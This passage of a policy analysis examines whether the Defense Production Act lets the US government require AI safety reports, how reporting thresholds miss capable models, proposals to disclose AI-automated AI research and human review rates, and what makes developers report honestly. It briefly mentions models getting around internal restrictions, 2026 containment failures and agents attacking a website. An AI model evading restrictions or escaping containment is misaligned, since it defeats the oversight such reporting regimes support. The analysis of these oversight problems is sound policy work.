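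Most of the dangers BIS asked about fit the definition fairly easily. A model that can find and exploit software flaws threatens power grids and telephone networks, and one that helps someone grow a pathogen threatens public health. BIS's argument about the reliability of military products adds a separate link to defence. A model that gives biased hiring advice has no such link, even though a safety regulator might want to know about it.

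The fullest case against the 2023 order is *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra argues that section 705 allows the President to collect information only to administer the Act, whose purpose is to ensure that essential goods are available. AI was not in short supply, since the industry took in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. The order also mentioned fraud, discrimination and worker displacement. Mehra concludes that the reports would mainly have helped prepare future regulation.

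Mehra is right that concerns about discrimination or jobs cannot support a demand under section 705, but those concerns come from the order's general statements of purpose and principle. The reporting requirement itself covered training, model weights and red-team tests, and BIS tied each to defence in its 2024 notice. The argument about supply is weaker, because section 705 explicitly covers studies of what an industry can do, and officials often cannot tell whether a capability is lacking until they ask.

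Others objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of modern manufacturing as moulding the parts. A simpler reply is that BIS proposed no restrictions. The objection would be stronger against a rule that limited what developers could train or release.

The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests, and they differ largely over the government's stated reason for requesting information. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Mehra also considers it lawful to require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. That would demand more of developers than the BIS proposal did.

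Under the Act, a safety agency's lawyers would have to present each risk as a defence risk, so the agency could easily ask about cyberattacks and foreign spies but would find it harder to ask about accidents that hurt only the developer's customers.

### Can a survey go on indefinitely?

The history of one-off surveys is a serious argument against the quarterly duty. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using the section to question private AI companies would meet "challenge and controversy", although he considered the authority strong.

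Both remarks appear in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), which argues that the proposal was lawful. Bullock observes that the DPA does not require a survey to end and that a president's comment on signing a bill is not binding. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the DPA is an emergency statute, but section 705 does not require an emergency for the collection of information, and BIS regularly surveys industries in peacetime.

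Bullock's reading is better, but the open-ended design still carried some legal risk. BIS had to define the scope and purpose of its inquiry in advance. It had explained its purposes at length, but it also reserved the right to ask about topics it had not listed. A company could have answered the questions on chips and red-team tests, then challenged a later question as outside the defined scope. BIS could have reduced this risk by publishing the scope of each round of questions before sending them.

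The requirement to check for existing data has also become harder to meet. In early 2024 no other agency was collecting comparable information. By late 2026 California was receiving reports from some of the same developers, so BIS would need to explain why those reports weren't adequate if it wanted to conduct a new survey. That would not be difficult, given how differently the laws define incidents and risks.

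### Would a court see a major new power?

Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts hesitate to read a vague statute as giving an agency a power of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court rejected a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mehra suggests that AI reporting could raise the same problem because compliance might delay products, and because state legislatures considered 694 AI bills in 2024, a sign of AI's political importance.

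The low cost of reporting weighs against applying the major questions doctrine, since even ten times BIS's estimate would amount to less than two full-time jobs at each company. Congress also expressly gave the President the power to demand reports, whereas in *West Virginia* the EPA had inferred the disputed power from an obscure provision. The doctrine would be a much greater threat to a rule that used the reports to decide which models could be sold.

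Mehra draws another test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court decision on an order by President Clinton about federal contractors. On this reading, a president's order needs a clear connection to the purposes of the statute behind it, and a general claim that the order will do some good isn't enough. Section 4.2 of the AI order explained little of that connection. BIS explained much more of it a year later, when it argued that integrating the models into military equipment, signal intelligence devices and cybersecurity software could soon matter to national defence.

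No court considered these arguments. Bullock thought any challenge would probably have to come from a developer covered by the rule, and the leading developers showed no interest in bringing one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer and secure handling of sensitive information. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. It also wanted BIS to use the information solely to ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", apparently because it worried that the reports might later be used for other purposes.

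### Compelled testing is harder to justify

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a "review system" that would give the government first access to AI models with strong hacking abilities. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), an article in Lawfare, argued that the President lacked the authority to impose one. It described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act. According to the article, the information power is meant for finding weak points in supply chains, and forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit neatly under any title.

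Ball and Frazier instead proposed voluntary testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, would run the tests, and the government's cybersecurity agency would use the results to help others prepare. Leading developers already gave CAISI access to their models, though no law required it.

The argument against compelled vetting is strongest against a compulsory wait before release, since section 705 gives officials no power to delay a product. It is less decisive on access, because the section lets the President inspect a company's property, and model weights are arguably property. BIS could therefore claim the right to examine a model at the developer's offices, though a court might well decide that Congress meant things like account books and warehouses. A demand for test results that a company already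 holds is much easier to defend, because those are plainly records. The 2024 proposal asked only for records and answers, so the objections to compelled vetting do not show that it was unlawful.

### The Act in 2026

The government has threatened to use the Act against an AI developer, though not to obtain safety reports. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains the legal background. The threat presumably relied on Title I, which lets the government force a company to accept a contract. No order against Anthropic under the Act has come to light.

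Such an order would have raised its own legal problem, because the current regulations let a company refuse a rated order for something it does not supply. Baker thought it unclear whether Title I can make a business provide a product it does not ordinarily offer. A model without its usual restrictions could be such a product.

The episode also gives developers a reason to be wary of reporting under section 705. The government could use their answers both to judge a model's safety and to decide what to order from them, and it might want the model with fewer safeguards.

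Congress has passed only short extensions of the Act since its six-year authorisation ran out, causing it to lapse in October and November 2025. A law passed that November extended it to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence bill in December extended it to 30 September. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then changed that date to 11 December 2026 and made no other change to the Act. The House approved the package on 1 September and the President signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of 5 December, no further extension has come to light.

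Congress is considering a longer renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act by five years and change several of its powers. One provision would generally limit controls on the civilian distribution of any material to one year, which would make it harder to turn Title I into a lasting licensing scheme for AI chips. In June 2026, Representative Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a five-year extension through the defence bill instead. Neither text appears to contain an amendment that would settle the status of AI safety reports.

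If the Act lapses again, some of its powers will survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the provisions that do not expire. They include section 708, so companies could still cooperate under voluntary agreements. Section 705 is not on the list, but by its own terms it continues for two years after the Act lapses, so BIS could still ask questions during that time. A developer could still object that the questions must help officials administer the Act, and that little would be left to administer with Titles I and III largely expired.

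## What information does each purpose need, and from whom?

A reporting duty under any statute needs a list of questions and a rule for deciding which companies must answer them. An official who wants to help the AI industry grow would write both differently from one who wants to keep its models safe.

### Ten things a government might ask

The table lists ten items that governments have asked developers about or might want to. Its last two columns are rough judgements of how long an answer stays useful and how much damage a leak would do.

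| Item | Who uses it | Decision it informs | How fast it dates | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Both | Whether chips and power will suffice; when to arrange safety tests | Weeks, as plans slip | High: reveals product plans |
| Size and place of clusters | Mostly industrial | Where to build power lines; who could train a large model | Months | Medium: locations help saboteurs |
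| Chips and power supply | Industrial | Subsidies and export controls | Months | Medium: reveals contracts |
| Ownership of model weights | Both | Whether a foreign buyer could take control; who can withdraw a model | Until a sale, theft or public release | Medium |
| Finances | Industrial | Whether a company needs loans or might fail | About a quarter | High for private companies, low for listed ones |
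| Red-team results | Safety officials and military buyers | Whether safeguards are adequate; whether the armed forces can rely on the model | With each new version | Very high: can contain instructions for misuse |
| Security measures | Both | Whether a spy or criminal could steal the weights | Months, or overnight after a break-in | Very high: helps attackers |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Safety | Whether a model needs tighter controls before release | Days or weeks | Very high: reveals future products |
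| Use of AI to develop AI | Mostly safety | Whether rules and tests can keep pace | Weeks | Very high: reveals research methods |
| Incidents | Safety | How to contain the harm and whom to warn | Hours or days | High until the company fixes the flaw |

The information that mainly interests industrial officials goes out of date over months, and a leak would mainly cost the company money. Safety officials need some information that goes out of date within days, and a few pieces of it would be dangerous if leaked. For example, a red-team report that explains how a tester got a model to help with a pathogen would be useful to anyone who wanted the same help.

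Ownership information is harder to assign to one purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, would require large, privately held developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company or did so in the previous five years. Listed developers would have to name only owners of 50% or more. This list would be useful to an official worried about foreign control, but a safety official would get more use from the contact people whom developers would also have to name. Neither list would show who holds copies of the model weights, since a company with only American shareholders may still keep copies with several cloud providers.

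Unreleased models have become much more important to safety officials. In December 2026, Anthropic published scores for three internal models, using its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the internal model from September scored 181.8, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by December, scored 179.4. An official who looked only at released models would have underestimated what the company could already do.

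### What a quarterly count can catch

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending that quadruples every year grows by about 41% every quarter (4^(1/4) ≈ 1.41). By the time the next report arrives, spending is therefore about 41% above the last quarterly figure, and could be four times the last annual figure. A developer's total changes too quickly for annual reports, though they may be frequent enough for a single data centre.

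An error of 41% is tolerable for most industrial decisions. Power lines and chip factories take years to build, so officials who plan them need the trend more than the exact number. They can also correct one quarter's errors in the next.

Quarterly reporting works much less well for safety. Anthropic's three internal models date from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored 10.5 points higher than the August one. Under the schedule BIS proposed in 2024, a company would have filed on 15 July and 15 October, and the August and September models would have appeared between those filings. During that time, an official could have known exactly how many computers the company had without knowing about either model.

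More frequent chip counts would only partly solve this, because two companies with identical hardware could be using it for different things. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) and publish how it divides the total among different uses. In the paper's example, a company developing AI at full speed uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable, while one that has deliberately slowed down uses 20% for that and 51% to serve customers.

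Dean and Larsen concede that simple logs would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to disguise their research as other work. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that is right, a shift from 66% to 20% would be easy to see, but a company could still hide a shift of only a few per cent of its compute.

### AI that builds AI

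In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to build new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the framework would let the federal government see more of this work while the White House task force was deciding how the government should deal with developers.

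ARI had already set out a scheme of this kind in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The scheme borrows its timetable from the rules for companies listed on US stock exchanges, which file quarterly accounts and announce major events as they happen. A developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research. If the degree of automation changed materially between reports, it would have four business days from discovering the change to file an extra report.

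The filings would be based on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each of four categories. A company could add its own estimates, such as the hours of researcher time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. Each filing would also describe how well people oversee the work. ARI asks whether people can intervene before the AI's output enters the wider research process, whether they have enough time and information to judge it, and whether the review procedures leave them in control of important decisions.

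Developers would also report what share of the AI's output people review. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes to its code in a day and its engineers review 200 of them, or 2%. If the agents make 100,000 changes a day by the next quarter and the engineers still review 200, the share falls to 0.2%.

ARI gives three reasons for singling out this activity. Automated research could speed up progress towards every other danger, including weapons and cyberattacks, until the government can't set and check standards fast enough to keep up. People also oversee less of the research as automation grows, so good reporting becomes harder to set up later. Finally, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, and most of the evidence is held by companies that have reasons to keep it private.

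These are safety reasons, and recent evidence supports them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

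Anthropic and an outside reader disagreed about what such evidence means. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. A confidential filing with fixed measures would let officials examine whether Anthropic had met the threshold without relying on either judgement.

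A weakness of ARI's four-day rule is that the developer has to decide when a change is material. If research speeds up a little every week, there may never be an obvious date to file. The quarterly figures would still show the trend, so the two kinds of filing work better together than alone.

The proposal mainly serves safety oversight. Industrial officials would also be interested in how fast the country's leading companies were improving, which they could learn from these reports. But they could plan subsidies or power supplies without knowing what share of code changes a person reviews.

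### Owners and users of hardware

An industrial survey has to reach well beyond frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half. A government that surveyed only those five would miss most of the world's AI hardware, and perhaps much of the hardware in its own country.

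Reporting would also have to distinguish chip owners from chip users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent computing power from cloud companies, and that Anthropic rents some of its capacity from Google. Suppose a cloud company owns 500,000 chips and rents 200,000 of them to a developer. If each company reports every chip it owns or rents, the government will count 700,000.

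The 2024 proposal covered anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster, whether or not they planned to train a model. That suited its industrial purpose. A safety official would learn less from the data center's owner, who may know that the chips are in use but not how the model behaves. Only the developer can answer questions about red-team tests or internal use.

### Where the laws draw the line

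Most regimes start with training compute and then use company size to decide which developers have heavier duties. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) compares the state and European thresholds. The table adds the 2024 proposal, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's August blueprint.

| Regime | Model or hardware test | Company test | Role of capability |
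|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations a second with a fast network | None | None in the trigger |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Strictest duties from $500 million in revenue | None in the trigger |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | As in California | As in California | None in the trigger |
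| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | None in the trigger |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 operations | None | A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | None in the trigger |
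| ARI blueprint | At least 10^26 operations | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | The regulator should adopt a capability test in time |

Revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply. It is a weak indicator of risk, because a laboratory may build a very capable model before it sells anything. Development spending is a better early sign, since a company has to pay for chips and researchers before it has a product. New York's law originally had a spending test of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, smaller models that learn from the output of larger ones. The state dropped both provisions when it adopted California's wording.

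In the American regimes, the revenue and spending tests apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's third-quarter bill would put it over the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold even if only a small part went on development. But a company with the same bill and no model above the compute threshold would have no duties under the Act.

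The laws also count operations differently. The 2024 proposal applied to "any" training run above the threshold, so a developer that trained a model in two runs of 0.7 × 10^26 operations each might have argued that neither counted. The FRONTIER Act adds the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so the two runs would total 1.4 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) California's statute uses almost the same wording as the FRONTIER Act. The EU's count is broader still, because the AI Act's recitals also mention computation used to make synthetic training data.

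None of these definitions adjusts for how precise the arithmetic is. Chips can do more operations a second with less precise numbers. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit. A month on the same cluster could therefore yield 0.5 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision or 2.2 × 10^26 at 8-bit, and only the 8-bit run would be reportable.

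### Strong models below the line

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, as the Center for Data Innovation recounts. It cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On that projection the main problem with the threshold is that it will soon cover too many models.

The threshold also misses strong models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them far less. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

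A different way of counting would probably not bring these models back over the American threshold. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure already includes training after the initial run, such as reinforcement learning. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count essentially the same training. Counting synthetic data as well might push some models over the threshold, but no American regime in the table clearly requires it.

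Anthropic may still be covered, because saying that "most" of its models fall below the threshold allows for a few above it. Nesov guesses that its larger Mythos and Fable models are among those few. OpenAI looks clearly covered, since Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, gives GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. But about half of the notable models in that database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so regulators would often have to rely on developers to report whether they were above the threshold.

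A law that covers a company may not cover all of its models. Suppose Developer A has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and five others with 6 × 10^25 each. Under the FRONTIER Act, its largest model makes it a frontier developer. If it also meets the financial tests, it has to register, name its owners and hire an auditor. But it only has to report incidents that involve "a frontier model of such developer", and its summaries of risks from internal use have the same limit. If one of the five smaller models broke into another company's systems, the bill would not require a report. California's law has a similar structure.

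Developer B has trained five models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and none larger, so it isn't a frontier developer under the bill, however much it earns or spends. In the EU, all of both developers' models would exceed the 10^25 threshold, and those on the European market would be presumed to pose systemic risk. This lower threshold would have to fall too if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for a given ability dropped by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and about 0.7 × 10^25 the year after, which is below the threshold.

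The regimes differ in how easily officials can respond. The European Commission can amend its thresholds and may cite better algorithms as a reason. California's law requires only an annual reassessment. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. This is a serious flaw given Kaplan's disclosure, because the department could exempt more companies as computing became cheaper, but only Congress could bring Developer B under the law.

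ARI's blueprint handles this better, because the regulator would have to review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and adjust it as compute became a poorer guide to capability. Until the regulator lowered the threshold, though, only companies that had used a great deal of compute on a single model would file reports on automated research. A company whose automated researchers were especially good at saving compute might not have to file.

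### Hardware for one purpose, capability for the other

Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on one training run misses much of that work, and industrial officials have little reason to care whether a company's chips produced one huge model or twenty smaller ones. They should therefore base their reporting trigger on all the chips a company owns or rents, and apply it to cloud companies as well as developers.

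Safety officials need to know what a model can do, and training measures can rank models incorrectly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is lower for models that compress text better. Kaplan objected that this measure doesn't capture anything reinforcement learning adds later. OpenAI's figures put the loss at 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for the reasoning model o3, yet Anthropic's index scored GPT-4.5 at 137 and o3 at 149. A rule requiring reports on models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3.

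Anthropic's models show the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to about 133 and then about 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the two companies measure loss on different data, and that Anthropic did not test all the models in the same configuration. Those differences weaken comparisons between the companies, but the ranking of GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss comes from a single set of measurements by OpenAI.

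A capability trigger would also be harder to evade. Kaplan pointed out that a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers pay for capability rather than low loss. To score below a capability threshold, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. Kaplan was discussing limits on development, but the argument applies equally to reporting thresholds.

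Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An overall test score can also hide a particular danger, since a model with average results may be unusually good at finding software flaws. The Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and to update it regularly. Such a definition would be more useful to a safety official than a single score, but CAISI would have to keep making difficult measurements to maintain it.

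Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability trigger gives no warning of a training run. A compute or spending threshold can give that warning, but models below it should still be covered if they later turn out to be dangerous. The EU comes closest to this arrangement. It presumes that models above a compute threshold are risky, and if a developer disputes this, it compares the model with the most advanced ones.

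Safety also depends on how a company uses a model. A model that answers staff questions is less worrying than the same model with permission to run experiments, change code and direct other agents. The company knows when it grants those permissions, and a duty to report at that point would cover an internal model that was helping to build its successor, however little compute was used to train it.

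## When do developers have reason to report candidly?

Only developers know most of what safety officials want to learn, such as when they give an internal model permission to change code or direct other agents. A reporting regime therefore depends heavily on whether developers have reason to answer honestly.

A developer has reason to answer the same questions differently depending on whether industrial or safety officials will read the answers. Suppose a questionnaire asks how much computing power the developer will have next year, how reliably its model follows instructions, and how good the model is at breaking into networks. If the officials might offer contracts or a faster connection to the power grid, the developer has reason to count data centres it hasn't finished and to call its model dependable. If they might delay a release, it has reason to write as little as possible about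 failures. Hacking skill is a selling point to a military buyer, but a safety regulator might restrict the model because of it.

A developer that expects industrial and safety officials to read the same file will probably leave out whatever could hurt it with either. Industrial officials then plan purchases without knowing how the model fails, and safety officials read mostly about its strengths. Outright lies are less likely, because reporting laws punish false statements and officials can check some answers, for instance by comparing chip counts with suppliers' sales. But they can't easily check red-team results or near misses, and a developer can mislead them about these by choosing what to mention.

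### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Economists have a simple model of when people own up. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start from an authority that catches only some offenders and ask what happens if offenders can also come forward. Applied to a company, the rule is:

report if R ≤ p × F

Here R is the company's loss from reporting, p is the chance that the authority finds out without a report, and F is the company's loss if it does. In the original model, R is just a reduced penalty for those who confess. A real company would also count staff time, bad press and lost business.

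The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. The full penalty F is $100 million in every row.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient has no other dealings with the company; p = 0.3 | $15 million | $30 million | Report |
| The recipient is also a customer, and reporting adds $20 million in expected lost contracts; p = 0.3 | $35 million | $30 million | Stay silent |
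| As above, with a safe harbour worth $10 million | $25 million | $30 million | Report |
| The recipient has no other dealings with the company, but the incident stayed inside its own network; p = 0.05 | $15 million | $5 million | Stay silent |

The incident and the penalty are the same in the first two rows. In the second, the company stays silent only because the official who reads the report can also take away its business.

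The result assumes that the $100 million already includes any contracts the company would lose if it were found out. If discovery would also lead the customer to withdraw $20 million of business on top of that, silence would cost 0.3 × $120 million, or $36 million, and the company would choose to report. Even then, the risk of losing the customer's business would have cut the advantage of reporting from $15 million to $1 million.

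The last row is a problem even without a customer. If a model gets around a restriction inside the company, probably nobody outside will ever hear of it, whereas a victim may notice if the model breaks into their computers. The company therefore has little to fear from not reporting the internal incident. Safety officials badly want to know about such incidents because these can warn them of a danger before anyone gets hurt.

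Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that a government can obtain reports without weakening deterrence. Suppose a company that stays silent about an incident has a 30% chance of losing $100 million, and the government sets the penalty for companies that come forward so that reporting costs them exactly $30 million in total. An incident then costs a company $30 million on average whether it reports or not, so it has as much reason to prevent one as before. The government saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and a company that dislikes gambling gains by swapping a risk for a certain loss. An early report can also leave time to limit the damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention this only in a footnote about toxic spills, but for a model loose on the internet it may matter more than the other benefits.

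The discount should depend on how likely discovery is when the company confesses. If the chance is 30%, the company should pay 30% of the full penalty. If a journalist is already asking questions and the chance has risen to 80%, it should pay 80%. A flat discount would let companies wait and confess only once discovery looked likely. This is a realistic worry, because LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several incidents that OpenAI admitted only after the Hugging Face break-in.

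The model also supports leaving trivial events out of a reporting duty, because somebody has to process every report. Kaplow and Shavell use the example of improper left turns, where handling each confession would cost more than the harm the turn was likely to do.

They thought that in practice governments often reduce the penalty for confessing by too little. The reduction is frequently modest even when an offender who keeps quiet has a good chance of escaping punishment altogether.

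### Reputation, staff and incidents nobody notices

Reputation is hard to fit into the formula because it can encourage or discourage reporting. A company may fear that a report will frighten its customers, or hope to look more trustworthy than rivals that publish nothing. The industry also has a collective reason to want reporting rules. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused.

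Employees who speak up raise p, the chance of discovery. If better whistleblower protection lifted p from 0.3 to 0.4, the company in the table would accept a reporting cost of up to $40 million, so it would report even to a customer and without a safe harbour. A power to investigate also raises p. After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by the ability to investigate serious incidents.

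A company can't report an incident it never noticed, whatever the reward or penalty. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxin. A developer that runs thousands of agents at once can easily be in a similar position. Heavy penalties that apply only to incidents a company knew about and hid may even make things worse, because the company could avoid them by not looking for incidents. A duty to report therefore needs to come with some duty to monitor.

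### Why pilots report to NASA

In aviation, the US government has separated collecting reports of mistakes from punishing them. In 1976 it created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to learn about mistakes before they led to crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and punishes pilots, asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognised its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the system.

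Anyone can submit a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. According to NASA, the analysts who read the reports are retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots. They keep the reporter's identity confidential. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the terms, invites reports of potential as well as actual problems, so people can also report near misses.

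The FAA also promises not to punish a pilot for a violation that the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days. The violation must be inadvertent, and the pilot must have a clean record for the previous five years. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards reports of either to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's summary, points out that the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, even though it waives the sanction.

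In the model, this brings R close to zero. The enforcer doesn't learn from a protected report who made the mistake, so filing one adds little risk. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the report cancels the penalty, so even a small chance of discovery makes the paperwork worthwhile.

People do use the system. According to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, it now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from ACSF, a foundation that works on charter flight safety, puts the monthly average for the first half of 2025 at about 11,000.

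Those numbers are good evidence that people in aviation trust the system. They are much weaker evidence of how many accidents it has prevented, because a rise in reports could mean more danger or more candour. ACSF faced the same problem in its own smaller programme, where monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. It attributed the fall to the season, better safety and better training, but conceded that participation might also have dropped.

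AI regulators could copy ASRS's use of a neutral recipient more easily than its confidentiality. When NASA removes a pilot's name from an account of a missed turn, the report could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but an account of several hundred agents attacking a website would identify the developer to anyone who follows the industry. Most ASRS reports also come from individuals, whereas the AI rules discussed so far require companies to report. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an engineer who reports that they connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. That engineer would need protection from their employer as well as from the government.

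Because the FAA excludes accidents from its promise, ASRS is a model for handling near misses and honest errors, but it offers little guidance on what to do when a developer's system has already hurt someone.

### A cyber law without a final rule

For serious events, the closer parallel is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, when the government had to rely on companies to volunteer information. Once a final rule takes effect, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

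The Act gives companies that report considerable protection. It bars lawsuits over the submission of a required report, keeps the report out of evidence, and generally stops regulators from taking action against a company based solely on its report. But a customer who lost data can still sue over the breach and prove the case with other evidence.

So far, no infrastructure company has had to rely on those protections for a mandatory report. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, although companies that volunteer information can use an older programme to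 ask for protection against its disclosure. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security caused some of the delay, but the rule's substance was also disputed, with many commenters wanting CISA to cover fewer companies, reduce the burden and align the rule with other federal reporting duties.

Unclear definitions have been a large part of the problem. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) observes that four years after CIRCIA passed, nobody had settled which incidents were serious enough to report. She expects the same difficulty with "critical safety incident", a term in the federal AI framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026.

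CIRCIA therefore can't yet show whether legal protection makes companies more candid. Enacting the protection wasn't enough to start reporting, because a company can't compare R with pF until it knows whether an event must be reported.

Neither the model nor the statute removes another disincentive to report. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, explained the agency's new reporting form by saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". That is a good reason for a government to want reports, but the company that detected the attack does the work, and most of the benefit goes to others.

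### Anthropic and the Pentagon

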